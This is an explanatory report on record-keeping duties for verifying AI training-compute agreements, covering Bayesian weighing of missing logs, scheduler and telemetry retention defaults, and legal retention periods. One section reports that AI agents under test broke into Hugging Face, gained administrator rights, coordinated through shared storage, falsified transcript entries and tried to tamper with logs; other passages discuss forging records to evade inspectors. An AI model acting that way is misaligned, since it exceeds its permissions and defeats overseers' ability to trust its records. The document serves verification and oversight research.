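# Record-retention duties and presumptions for missing AI compute and training records

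## Why a duty to keep records gives a missing record weight

A record-retention duty requires someone to keep certain records for a set time and produce them on request. Governments have long imposed such duties on businesses, most familiarly for financial transactions. An international agreement on artificial intelligence could require the companies and state bodies that run AI data centers to keep records of which models their chips trained, how they scheduled the work and how much power the site drew. It could also specify in advance what follows if some of those records are missing. No agreement now in force appears to do this, but researchers have published detailed designs for checking compliance with AI agreements, and several depend on records that the data center itself keeps.

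### Who holds the evidence

An agreement of this kind starts with a rule about large training runs. The rule might forbid runs above a certain size, or allow them on conditions such as prior approval or agreed safety tests. Size usually means training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, uses "compute threshold" to mean the amount of computing above which a violation becomes possible.

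The capacity of a data center is easier to count in chip-hours, where one chip-hour is one AI chip available for one hour. Converting between chip-hours and FLOP requires only the chip's speed. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), one of the earliest full proposals for monitoring training runs, puts the speed of Nvidia's H100 chip at about 10^15 operations per second, or 3.6 × 10^18 per chip-hour if the chip never idles. At that rate, a run of 10^25 FLOP would need about 2.8 million chip-hours, which 10,000 chips could supply in under twelve days. Real training runs get less than the full rate out of their chips, so the run would take longer, but it could still start and finish within a few weeks of missing records at one large site.

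The operator is the company or state body that runs the data center, and the inspectorate is the body that checks compliance with the agreement. Technical papers call them the Prover and the Verifier. The operator starts out with nearly all the evidence. As Shavit points out, a beneficial training run and a criminal one need the same hardware and may differ only in their code and data, so an outside observer who has found the building still knows little about what goes on in it. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, reaches the same view about states. Satellite images and intelligence work can give a general picture of another country's computing, but they do not reliably show in detail what it computes. The inspectorate therefore needs the operator's cooperation, much of which consists of providing records.

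Inspectors also arrive after the fact. Shavit's design lets them work out from a sample of chips and their records whether a forbidden run took place in the past few months, which keeps the inspectorate small. Assuming a world stock of 10 million chips, Shavit estimates that about 232 inspectors could detect a run of 10^25 FLOP within 30 days of its end, with 90% probability. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, had 280 active inspectors in 2021. A staff of that size cannot watch every site in real time, and it can reconstruct past runs only if someone has kept records of them.

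Shavit divides that task between the chip and the operator. At random moments, the chip's built-in software copies part of the model being trained and computes a hash of the copy. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes if the file changes but does not reveal its contents. The operator keeps a training transcript: the data, settings, code and intermediate checkpoints needed to show how the model was trained. Later, the inspectorate takes a hash and asks the operator for the copied data and the transcript that account for it.

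Hashes can also reveal that a record is missing. If the inspectorate holds a hash from 3 March and the operator cannot produce the matching file, a record once existed and the operator has either lost or withheld it. Without the hash, or some other sign that a record ought to exist, the inspectorate could not tell a lost file from one that never existed.

### What a rule can attach to a gap

A gap is a stretch of chip-hours for which a required record is absent, unreadable or fails its integrity check. Suppose the inspectorate asks a site with 10,000 chips for its logs and finds ten days missing, a gap of 2.4 million chip-hours. The agreement could attach three consequences to this gap.

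The inspectorate could treat a missing record as a breach of the record-keeping duty, whatever the chips were doing at the time. It would then only have to prove that the agreement required the record and that the operator does not have it. But if the penalty for a missing log is a fine, while the penalty for a forbidden training run is loss of the right to operate, an operator that has carried out such a run has an incentive to lose the log.

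The agreement could instead substitute a value for the missing measurement. At the full H100 rate, 2.4 million chip-hours come to about 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP, and the rule could add that amount to the operator's account as though the chips had spent all ten days training. Nobody has to find the operator guilty, because the number only enters the compute accounting, which checks that declared workloads add up to the computing the site could have done. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes the aim of such accounting as showing that too few unverified chip-hours remain for a violation. A gap in the records leaves more unverified hours, and a high substitute value counts them against the operator. With a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, the ten missing days would stay under the threshold by themselves but exceed it if the rule added them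 to a declared run of moderate size.

The harshest option is a presumption that the operator broke the training rule itself. A presumption is a fact that a rule treats as established once someone has shown another fact, here the ten-day gap in the records. If contrary evidence can displace it, the presumption is rebuttable, and in practice it moves the burden of proof from the inspectorate to the operator. The operator then has to show what the chips did during the gap, perhaps with power readings from the grid company, a customer's own copy of the job, or checkpoints from before and after.

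Published proposals already contain early versions of the first and last of these options. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) note in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that if a party refuses to cooperate with verification, an agreement could define the refusal as a procedural violation, or could presume that it indicates a substantive one, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation. Shavit likewise compares verification with a financial audit, where refusing to comply is itself an indication of guilt. But both passages concern refusal, which is a choice, whereas a record can also be lost when a disk fails. Treating gaps the same way requires explaining why a missing record should count against an operator that says it lost the record by accident.

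Another option is to let the inspectorate decide the consequence of a gap case by case. Baker and colleagues list possible responses to ambiguous evidence, ranging from a request for clarification to a focused investigation, more intrusive methods, and an emergency shutdown of some or all of the operator's AI clusters. They also include partial penalties, which would deter a party from assembling a serious violation out of many small ambiguous ones. An operator could do this with gaps by spreading its missing hours over many sites and months. Case-by-case discretion suits an inspectorate that all parties trust, but between rivals every gap would probably lead to a negotiation over its meaning.

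### How much a gap proves

Without a retention duty, a missing log proves little. Operators delete logs to save storage, or never create them. Some have promised their customers not to keep data, and Baker and colleagues mention that prominent AI companies offer "zero data retention" options. Both honest and dishonest operators can give these reasons, but a retention duty rules out most of them. An honest operator that knows it must produce a log in two years' time will make backups and test them. Fewer honest operators will then have missing logs, so a missing log is more suspicious.

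Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, puts a number on this. The chance that an operator with a gap has committed a violation is

P(violation | gap) = P(gap | violation) × P(violation) ÷ P(gap)

where P(gap) counts the gaps of violators and of compliant operators together. As an illustration, take 1,000 inspections and suppose that 2% of them, or 20, concern an operator that has broken the training rule. Suppose also that half of the violators leave a gap, which makes 10. If there is no retention duty and 5% of the 980 compliant operators have a gap as well, that adds 49 innocent gaps. The inspectorate then faces 59 gaps, of which 10 hide a violation, and the chance that any one of them does is about 17%. Now let a retention duty cut the rate of innocent gaps to 0.5%. Only about 5 innocent gaps remain beside the same 10 guilty ones, and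 the chance rises to about 67%.

Violators behave the same way in both cases. The evidence is stronger with the duty because compliant operators keep records more carefully. Its strength depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the gap rate among violators divided by the gap rate among compliant operators. This ratio is 10 without the duty (50% against 5%) and 100 with it.

Even at 67%, about one gap in three has an innocent explanation. That figure may be enough to ask the operator for an explanation and to count a failure to give one against it, but it is a poor basis for a finding that the operator cannot contest. The severity of the consequence is a separate choice, which depends on how bad it is to punish an innocent operator and how bad it is to miss a guilty one.

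Complete records only partly clear an operator. In both versions of the example, the chance of a violation at a site without a gap is still about 1%, half of what it was before, because half of the violators left no gap. Only a check of what the records contain could expose those violators.

### What the calculation assumes

The numbers above are made up, and changing them shows where the argument is weak. The table uses the same formula with one or two inputs changed at a time.

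| Situation | Chance of violation before inspection | Violators who leave a gap | Compliant operators who leave a gap | Chance of violation, given a gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No retention duty | 2% | 50% | 5% | 17% |
| Retention duty | 2% | 50% | 0.5% | 67% |
| Duty, and most violators learn to avoid gaps | 2% | 5% | 0.5% | 17% |
| Duty, and violators have no more gaps than anyone else | 2% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 2% |
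| Duty, as a trusting government would see it | 0.2% | 50% | 0.5% | 17% |
| Duty, as a suspicious government would see it | 20% | 50% | 0.5% | 96% |

The most doubtful assumption is that violators still leave gaps half the time after the duty takes effect. The technical proposals do not assume this. Shavit models the operator as a "covert adversary", one that will break the rule only if it can still appear compliant, and Harack and colleagues use the same idea. Such an operator would see that gaps now count against it and make sure to leave none. A gap then loses its value as evidence, as the third and fourth rows show.

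The duty is still useful, because an operator that dares not leave a gap has to put something in its place. A true record would show the violation, so a violator has to forge one that matches the hashes, the power readings and the rest of the site's accounts, and that may have to survive a partial rerun of the training. The duty therefore pushes violators from deletion towards forgery, and its value depends on how well the inspectorate can detect forgeries. Shavit thinks it plausible that a suite of tests could reliably expose a fake transcript, but treats this as a problem still to solve. Baker and colleagues list tests for code and data built to deceive a partial rerun among their open research challenges. A violator could also hide unregistered chips from the inspectorate, and the retention duty would not cover them.

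The last two rows of the table concern the starting estimate. Nobody knows how often states or companies would violate an agreement that does not exist, and rivals are unlikely to agree on a figure. With identical gap rates, a government that trusts the other side would put the chance of a violation at 17%, and a suspicious one would put it at 96%. Both could reason correctly from their own starting estimates and still argue indefinitely about a single missing week of logs. This is perhaps the best argument for agreeing on the consequence of a missing record in advance, when neither side knows whose records will go missing.

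The example also assumes that the duty cuts innocent gaps to a tenth, but a treaty duty does not by itself prevent accidental loss. If the agreement requires records that data centers do not yet keep, innocent gaps could become more common at first because there would be more records to lose. An inspectorate would need to measure the rate of innocent gaps before relying on it, and keep measuring as equipment changed.

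The calculation also treats every gap alike, although a large training run might fit within ten missing days but not ten missing minutes. It would give the wrong result if the inspectorate counted related gaps as separate evidence. One faulty storage system can produce twenty gaps in a night, and together they are hardly stronger evidence than one gap.

### Where things stand in late 2026

The published designs are not yet ready for use. Scher and Thiergart judged in 2024 that the vast majority of the verification methods they surveyed needed years of research, although physical access to data centers could often substitute for the missing technology. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could evade the chip-based and sensor-based methods until research advances considerably, but that whistleblower programs and staff interviews could start with little preparation. Harack and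 colleagues rate rules on data center computations as impossible to verify if states adopted them today, but verifiable after five years of serious effort.

Diplomacy has so far concentrated on sharing information about AI and on its military use. In September 2026 the United States and China set up a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents to each other. Official statements describe the dialogue's purpose as an exchange of views on risks and benefits (ChinaTechNews.com, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). In November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to share practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After the two presidents met in Shenzhen that month, he said they had agreed to keep humans involved in military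 decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). None of these announcements mentions limits on training runs or a duty to keep computing records. President Trump told the Asia-Pacific summit in the same city that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI (The Daily Jagran, *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'*, 2026).

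The White House accord with six American technology companies is somewhat closer to the subject because it involves audits. But the accord, which the companies signed in September, is voluntary and covers internal controls, auditing and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Under the first deadlines, which the White House announced on 3 December, each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by the end of 2026, and to have minimum standards for its internal controls by 31 January 2027 (CNA, 2026, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*). An auditor will presumably want to see records, but the announced milestones do not specify which ones a company must keep, for how long, or what happens if it cannot find them. Domestic and regional law goes further on retention periods.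 The EU AI Act requires technical documentation of high-risk systems to be kept for ten years and their logs for at least six months, as *Verification-Time Dependency on a Disappearing Evaluator* (2026) explains.

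## What training, scheduling and power records data centers keep today

Where no such law applies, software settings determine how long most records of a training run are kept. Data center staff need records to allocate chips, find faults and bill customers, and each program they use has a default retention period. Administrators can change the defaults, and large AI developers rarely publish their settings. But the defaults indicate what an inspectorate would find at a site where nobody had planned for an inspection.

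### Job accounting

On a shared cluster, a program called a scheduler decides whose job runs on which machines and when. Slurm, an open-source scheduler that many research and AI clusters use, can record every job in an accounting database. Each entry lists the user, the account to charge, the start and end times, the machines, the number of chips and whether the job finished or failed.

An inspectorate can calculate chip-hours directly from these entries. For example, a job that held 4,096 chips for 14 days used about 1.38 million chip-hours. If the chips were H100s running at full rate, the job could have performed at most about 5 × 10^24 operations. The entry gives only this maximum because it does not record how heavily the chips were used or what they computed. The user also chooses the job's name, so a name like "weather-test" is not proof of what the job did. Slurm can also store the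 script that launched the job. The script is more informative than the name, but it may be a single line that starts a program stored elsewhere.

Slurm keeps records in its database unless an administrator sets an age for purging them, according to an older manual page from Debian, a distributor of Linux software. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, has the same default for its managed version of Slurm, but the records last only as long as the cluster exists, according to its *defaultPurgeTimeInDays* documentation. Cloud customers often set up a cluster for one project and delete it afterwards, so a finished project's records could disappear without anyone having chosen to purge them.

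Nielsen (2025), in *Plans to introduce purging parameters for the database job_script_table*, told Slurm's developers that his site never purges job information and still has accounts of all jobs from years back. He asked about a way to purge the stored scripts separately. Support staff had explained that one setting governs both the scripts and the job entries, and that a site storing scripts might want to purge sooner because they take up so much space. Purging sooner would also delete the accounting entries, which are small and useful.

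An administrator can have Slurm write the entries to an archive file before purging them. SchedMD, the company that develops Slurm, says these files go in the /tmp folder by default. Many Linux systems clear that folder at every restart, so an archive may not last long unless someone moves it.

Kubernetes, the other widely used system for running jobs on clusters, has no built-in accounting database. It tracks the cluster's current state and issues short notices called events when, for example, a job starts or a machine fails. By default it deletes events after one hour. Developers of the cloud platform StarlingX treated this as a defect because an hour is too short to see what happened when something goes wrong (*kubernetes api-server event time to live needs to be increased*). Cloud providers may store events for longer. In *What is the shelf life of K8s events in GKE*, aritraghosh reported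 seeing events more than an hour old on Google's managed service. The answer on Google's forum was that each cluster can have its own setting and that users should treat events as best-effort data.

Kubernetes can also keep an audit log of the requests that users and programs send to its control server, such as requests to start or delete a job. This log would be more useful to an inspectorate than events, but it is off by default. Tenable's *CIS Kubernetes v1.9.0 Level 1 Master.audit*, a check based on a widely used security benchmark, recommends keeping it for at least 30 days. The same training run could therefore leave a permanent entry at a Slurm site and hardly any trace at a Kubernetes site whose operator has installed nothing extra.

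### Chip telemetry

Every modern AI chip reports its temperature, power draw, memory use and utilisation. Monitoring software reads these values every few seconds and sends them to a database. The database is often Prometheus, an open-source program that deletes data after 15 days by default.

Telemetry can lower the upper limit that job accounting gives. If the chips in the illustration worked at 40% of their full rate, the job performed about 2 × 10^24 operations instead of 5 × 10^24. But the utilisation figure in Nvidia's standard tool is only the percentage of time during which at least one program was running on the chip, so a chip that spends half its time waiting for data from other chips can still show 100%. Nvidia's data center software also has counters for the circuits that do most of the arithmetic in training, which are much closer to what an inspectorate needs if the operator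 has chosen to collect them.

Telemetry is weaker evidence of what the chips were computing. In a large training run thousands of chips work in step, while the load from serving customers rises and falls with demand. Power readings from an honest operator will often show the difference, but a dishonest one could try to disguise it. Scher and Thiergart think it is probably difficult to classify workloads from power consumption alone when a state is trying to deceive the inspectorate. They consider it more feasible if inspectors get temporary access to the code, because the inspectors could then collect readings from known workloads.

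### Experiment logs and checkpoints

The people training a model keep their own records. Experiment-tracking programs such as MLflow and Weights & Biases store the settings of each run and plot its loss, the measure of error that training is meant to reduce. A loss curve that falls over several weeks, together with the model's size and the amount of data, is good evidence of a training run and can be used to estimate the run's compute directly. MLflow keeps runs until a user deletes them, and even then holds the data until someone runs a separate clean-up command.

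These logs are weak evidence because the research team that keeps them has the most to hide. It can switch tracking off, log to a private machine or enter false settings. If the team is a cloud customer, the data center operator may never see the logs, and a duty that binds only the operator would not cover them.

Checkpoints are copies of the model that the training program saves at intervals so that it can resume after a crash. They are the hardest of these records to explain away, because an inspector can load one, briefly resume training from it and compare the result with the next checkpoint. With a common training method, a full checkpoint takes about 14 bytes per parameter (one of the model's adjustable numbers), so a checkpoint of a trillion-parameter model takes about 14 terabytes.

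The number of checkpoints kept by default depends on the training software. The training program in Hugging Face's Transformers library keeps every checkpoint unless the user sets a limit, while PyTorch Lightning, another popular library, keeps only one. Developers of the largest models generally write their own training code and decide how many to keep. They need only the most recent checkpoints to recover from a crash, and they have a strong financial reason to overwrite the rest.

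### Network, power and billing records

A network flow log has one line for each connection, giving the two addresses, the times and the number of bytes, but not the content. It can show a large dataset arriving or a finished model leaving. It usually misses the most informative traffic, which passes between chips during training, because that traffic travels over a separate high-speed network. Baker and colleagues propose vetted devices that would intercept this traffic, but they list analyzing it as an unsolved problem. Customers of the large clouds generally have to turn flow logs on. By default, AWS's log service then keeps them indefinitely and Google's keeps them for 30 days.

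Operators measure power at several points, from individual servers and racks to the whole building, to avoid overloading circuits and to plan cooling. How long they keep the readings varies because each site has its own building management system. Many of these systems replace older detailed readings with hourly or daily averages. The averages can show that a hall was busy, but they may hide the short, regular swings in power that suggest training.

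The electricity bill has an advantage over the records above because it comes from the utility, not the operator. If 10,000 H100 chips run at their rated 700 watts for ten days, the utility's meter will register the 1,680 megawatt-hours used by the chips alone. The bill doesn't show whether the chips spent those ten days on forbidden training or on answering customers' questions, and it leaves out any electricity that the site generates for itself. It is mainly useful for checking the other records, since an operator that declares its chips idle has to explain what used the power. Baker and colleagues propose a stricter check, in which inspectors compare trusted power readings with the consumption expected from the declared workloads. They list predicting that consumption accurately enough as another open problem.

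Cloud bills record which customer rented how many machines, of what type and for how long. Providers and customers both hold copies, so neither could convincingly alter the record alone. AWS shows customers the past 13 months in its standard cost tool and can also deliver detailed usage files, which stay in the customer's storage until the customer deletes them. Tax law requires providers to keep invoices for longer. But a customer who reserves machines for a year pays whether it uses them or not, and a company that trains on its own chips may send no invoice. Several of the largest developers own at least some of the data centers they use, so billing records are a poor source for some of the training runs most important to an agreement.

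| Record | Who creates it | Default lifetime | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slurm job accounting | Operator's scheduler | No limit, but may end with the cluster | Chip-hours per job and user | What the job computed |
| Kubernetes events | Operator's cluster software | 1 hour | Recent starts and failures | Anything older |
| Kubernetes audit log | Operator's cluster software | Off; 30 days or more recommended | Who started or deleted a job | How hard the chips worked |
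| Chip telemetry | Operator's monitoring software | 15 days in Prometheus | How busy and hot the chips were | Reliably, whether they were training |
| Experiment logs | Team training the model | Until deleted (MLflow) | Settings and progress of a run | Runs that the team did not log |
| Checkpoints | Training program | All or only one, depending on the library | The state of the model at a given moment | Steps between checkpoints, unless rerun |
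| Network flow logs | Cloud provider or operator | Often off; then no limit (AWS) or 30 days (Google) | Large transfers in or out | Traffic between chips |
| Rack and building power readings | Operator | Varies by site | When a hall was busy | Which workload used the power |
| Electricity bill | Utility company | Set by the utility and by law | Total consumption | Individual jobs; power generated on site |
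| Cloud bill | Cloud provider | 13 months in AWS's standard tool; invoices longer | Machines rented, by customer | Use of reserved machines; a company's own chips |

### What published records look like

Several companies and laboratories have released such records for research. The examples here all date from before 2025 and cover clusters that are small by current standards, so they are useful as history and for showing the format.

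Microsoft's Philly trace covers more than 100,000 jobs from 2017. It lists when each job started and stopped, which chips it was assigned, and how busy those chips were each minute. An inspectorate could easily add up chip-hours from the trace but could not tell which models the jobs trained.

Alibaba's trace covers two months of 2020 on more than 6,000 chips. Before publishing it, the company shifted all the dates by a constant amount that kept the hour and weekday correct. Researchers can still study daily patterns, but an inspectorate could not match the jobs with a particular electricity bill. Only a small share of the jobs have a label for the type of model.

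The Acme trace, from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, is closer to what an agreement would need because it concerns the development of large language models. It covers six months of 2023 and 4,704 chips in two clusters, one running Slurm and the other Kubernetes. It combines scheduler records with chip and power readings. The laboratory evidently kept job records on its Kubernetes cluster too, so the short default retention period there can be changed through configuration.

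None of the three traces includes the training code, the data or the checkpoints. Their publishers left out whatever they considered sensitive, and an inspectorate with legal powers could ask for more. But the published parts indicate that the records an operator is willing to show outsiders are those about quantity.

Meta trained the language model OPT-175B in 2021 and 2022 and released it in 2022. During training, the engineers on duty kept a logbook of when the run crashed, which machines they replaced, how the loss behaved and when they changed the settings. A reader can follow their decisions from day to day, and faking such a record in full would take a lot of work. However, the engineers wrote it for their colleagues and noted what seemed important at the time, so a missing entry for a given day is weak evidence that nothing happened.

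The logbook also shows that a training run is rarely a single job. The OPT-175B team had to restart dozens of times in about two months, and a scheduler normally treats each resubmission as a new job. An inspectorate looking for one very long entry could miss such a run. The inspectorate would have to link many shorter jobs, and an operator that wanted to hide the run could submit those jobs under different names and users.

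### Reconstructing the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

A recent investigation shows how much people can learn from records of this general kind. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on a cybersecurity benchmark broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent here is a model that does a task by running commands on a computer. Hugging Face and OpenAI each investigated, and OpenAI invited staff from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, to examine how the agents behaved.

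Hugging Face, the victim of the attack, used language models to help analyse an action log of more than 17,000 recorded events, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes a fuller account from the company, which counts about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. Its investigators recovered these actions from logs on an outside computing service that the agents had used, and matched them with Hugging Face's own logs. The count includes only the actions they could recover.

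OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 drew on a wider set of records: alerts from security monitoring, logs of web requests that passed through OpenAI's systems, files from an outside account that the agents had used for storage, and transcripts of the agents' work, including their written reasoning. It also drew on the storage of a software repository that agents had compromised before the attack. Staff had taken that system offline on 5 July and preserved its contents before bringing a rebuilt version into use. Nobody knew then that the contents would matter to a larger investigation, and a more hurried team might have wiped them. The report's timeline goes back to 20 April, three months before OpenAI connected its agents with the attack.

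Establishing that connection required both companies' separate records of the same events. On 20 July OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files it had preserved from the agents' outside storage account, and contacted the company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials, and its investigators had found the name of an OpenAI server and the same storage account. An inspectorate could likewise check an operator's records against those of a customer or utility.

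Some of the records needed for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) were missing or unreliable. The investigation relied on about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of a storage area where the agents had left messages for one another. That area held about 20 million entries, 1.2 million of which made up more than 70,000 messages and files. The transcripts gave approximate start and end times for each agent but no times for individual actions. OpenAI told the investigators that it could not reconstruct the action times within the available time and computing budget. The investigators estimated them and checked the method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved.

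Most transcripts also lacked a small part of the agent's activity, partly because the agents' working environments had reset, and an unknown share of transcripts appeared to end early. METR estimated the loss by drawing 100 messages at random from the storage area and searching the transcripts for the action that had produced each one. The agents in its collection accounted for well over 95% of the relevant messages, but the collection contained only a little over 90% of the agents' activity in the storage area. This test of completeness is simple and rather good, but it works only when a second record of the same activity exists.

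METR also estimates that agents deliberately falsified entries in more than 7% of the transcripts. The cases it found were small experiments and easy to spot. It found no sign that agents had succeeded in deleting or rewriting logs afterwards, but could not rule it out. Agents had gained administrator rights over the system that held the messages by 19 July, and OpenAI did not make the copy until 20 July. METR had no transcripts from those last days and did not check for changes.

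OpenAI's account is more reassuring. It reports that agents tried to tamper with their records, but that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. This is compatible with METR's account if OpenAI's monitors read a different copy of the logs from the one METR received, but neither report establishes whether they did. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not set out to confirm its claims. OpenAI's report lists no missing logs, but it announces a common minimum of monitoring across all research environments, which suggests that monitoring had differed between them.

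METR's access also depended on the company under investigation. OpenAI first provided about 285 transcripts, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out the limits of this selection, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts that matched a simpler and broader search, including some from the first set. Many were millions of tokens (pieces of words) long, too much for three people to read in the six days they spent at OpenAI. They delegated most of the reading to AI agents, which made mistakes. In one early draft, an agent overlooked a large amount of data, and no one noticed for some time. An inspectorate with full legal access would also have too much to read, and more records would make the problem worse.

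The investigation was easier than a treaty inspection would be, because OpenAI wanted to know what had happened and the reconstruction began within days of the attack. It also concerned what agents did and wrote, whereas an inspectorate would mostly ask how much computing a site had performed and for what purpose.

### What would be left after two months

At a site that uses default settings throughout, an inspectorate arriving 60 days after a suspected training run ended would find the electricity bills, any cloud invoices and, if the cluster still existed, the Slurm accounting records. The final model would probably survive, as would the experiment logs unless the research team had deleted them. Kubernetes events would have disappeared within an hour of being written, the last chip telemetry after 15 days and flow logs on Google's cloud after 30 days. Many of the intermediate checkpoints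 would probably have been deleted before the run ended.

Operators thus routinely keep mainly the records that someone needs for billing or planning. These can show that many chips were busy and who was using them. Operators routinely overwrite the bulkier, more technical records, which include most of the evidence about what the chips were doing. For much of this material, a retention duty would only require operators to change a setting and buy storage. Intermediate checkpoints would cost far more to keep, and by default none of this software makes the random hashed copies that Shavit's design relies on.

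## Which records must be kept, and for how long

Existing AI laws would add little to the evidence that software keeps by default. They mostly require developers to keep documents about a model's design, testing and safety, and some also require them to document the amount of computing used in training. But none of the laws and bills discussed here appears to require the scheduler logs, chip readings or checkpoints that an outsider would need to check that amount.

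### What AI laws require

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires systems the Act classifies as high-risk, which include many used in hiring and policing, to be able to record events concerning their use automatically throughout their lifetime. If a system identifies people remotely from their faces, for example, its log must give the start and end of each use, the database it searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. Articles 19 and 26 require the developer and the organisation using the system to keep the logs each controls for at least six months. An inspectorate could learn from these logs how a system behaved, but not how much computing went into training it.

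These duties do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act to postpone them until December 2027 for sensitive uses such as hiring, and until August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety approval. The amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). They did not change the retention periods.

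The ten-year period that the EU AI Act's *Article 18* sets for a high-risk system's technical documentation also covers quality-management documents and approval decisions.

General-purpose models, such as the language models behind chatbots, have their own rules. Article 53, as reproduced by the legal publisher Better Regulation, requires their developers to document the training process and give regulators the documentation on request. Annex XI of the Act requires the documentation to include at least the number of operations used in training, the training time and the model's energy consumption. The number of operations is the closest the Act comes to a record of training compute, but it is only a total, so a developer could write it down, delete every log behind it and still have the required document.

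The General Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary EU code, explains how developers can meet these duties. Freshfields' *The final general purpose AI code of practice* explains that signatories keep the model documentation, including compute and energy figures, for ten years after the model goes on the market. They must also keep safety and risk-management records for at least ten years and reports of serious incidents for at least five, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

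The ten-year retention period for technical documentation starts when the product reaches the market or enters service. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research or prototyping before release. The period might therefore never start for a company that trained a very large model and kept it for internal research. An agreement about training runs would need a retention period that starts with the run.

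American state laws also concentrate on safety documents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. A developer that blacks out part of a published document must keep the full text for five years. New York's legislature passed a stricter rule in the 2025 version of its RAISE Act, which would have required developers to keep safety protocols and detailed test results for as long as a model was in use, plus five years. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amendments bringing it closer to California's law, and it takes effect in January 2027. Both laws use a threshold of 10^26 training operations to decide which models they cover, but neither appears to require developers to keep the logs that would show whether a model exceeds it.

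US Senator Mark Warner introduced two relevant bills in July 2026. The Secure AI Act would give the National Security Agency access to the most capable models at least 21 days before release (King & Spalding, *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*, 2026). Developers would have to supply the model's weights (its parameters) and the software needed to run it. The agency could test what the model can do, but it would not receive a history of how the developer trained it. The bill defines the models it covers by capability, so applying it would not require a compute figure either.

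Warner's other bill concerns data centers with a power demand of 25 megawatts or more, whether or not they run AI. Their owners would have to report electricity and water use every year, and those who knowingly failed to do so could face penalties of up to $100,000 a day. An inspectorate could use the electricity figures as a coarse outside check. If each H100 chip needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of servers and cooling, a 25-megawatt site holds some 18,000 chips. At 40% of their full rate, these could perform 10^25 operations in about 16 days, or 4% of the year, so an annual total would not reveal such a run. King & Spalding thought it unlikely that Congress would pass either bill in its current form before the session ended. Neither the firm nor *A Framework for America's AI Future* (2026), from Senator Mark Warner's office, mentions a duty to keep computing logs.

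### Retention periods in other fields

The table lists the AI rules alongside some much older record duties from finance, trade and nuclear inspection. SEC Rule 17a-4 applies to American broker-dealers, which are firms that trade securities for customers or for themselves. MiFID II is the EU's main law on investment firms. The last row refers to INFCIRC/153, the International Atomic Energy Agency's model for agreements that let it inspect all of a country's declared nuclear material.

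| Rules | Records | Period | Clock starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Logs of use | At least 6 months | Not stated |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Technical documentation | 10 years | Release |
| EU code of practice | Model documentation | 10 years | Release |
| California SB 53 | Text blacked out in published documents | 5 years | Not stated |
| SEC Rule 17a-4 | Ledgers and daily transaction records | 6 years | Creation |
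| SEC Rule 17a-4 | Order tickets and business messages | 3 years | Creation |
| MiFID II | Calls and messages about client orders | 5 years, or 7 on request | Creation |
| US and EU anti-money-laundering rules | Customer identity and transactions | 5 years | End of the customer relationship, or the transaction |
| US export controls | Export transactions | 5 years | Last export, re-export or other end of the transaction |
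| US sanctions | Transactions | 10 years | Transaction |
| INFCIRC/153 | Nuclear accounting and operating records | At least 5 years | Not stated |

Five years is the most common retention period, often because it matches the time authorities have to bring a case. In American sanctions law, for example, Congress extended that time limit from five years to ten in 2024, and the Treasury then doubled the retention period to match. The EU's AI rules do not align the two periods. Under the amendments by the European Parliament and Council, the AI Office, which enforces part of the AI Act, has five years from an infringement to impose a fine. But a high-risk system's logs may lawfully be deleted after six months, so for most of those five years the AI Office might have to argue its case without them.

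The date a retention period starts can matter as much as its length. A bank that opens an account in 2020 and closes it in 2035 must keep the customer's identity documents until 2040, because the five-year period begins when the relationship ends. If the period began when the account opened, the bank could discard the documents in 2025, while the customer was still using the account. Similarly, if the period for training records started when each record was created, a developer could discard records from the first week of a long training run before the run finished.

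The nuclear rules are the closest model for an AI agreement because they come from a treaty system and bind states, which must make sure that each facility keeps records. INFCIRC/153 requires accounts of how much nuclear material a facility holds, and operating records such as the calibration of tanks and instruments. An inspector who doubts the accounts can weigh the material, but chip-hours leave no material to measure afterward, so an AI inspectorate would depend more heavily on records than a nuclear one does. This is a reason to base the retention period on how long inspectors will need the evidence, instead of copying the usual five years.

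### Working out a period

A record from the first day of a training run must survive until the run ends, an inspector looks at it and any dispute about it closes. The retention period is therefore

R = L + I + D

where L is the length of the longest plausible run, I is the time from the end of the run until an inspection, and D is the time needed to open and settle a dispute. The following example is an illustration, not a figure from any existing agreement.

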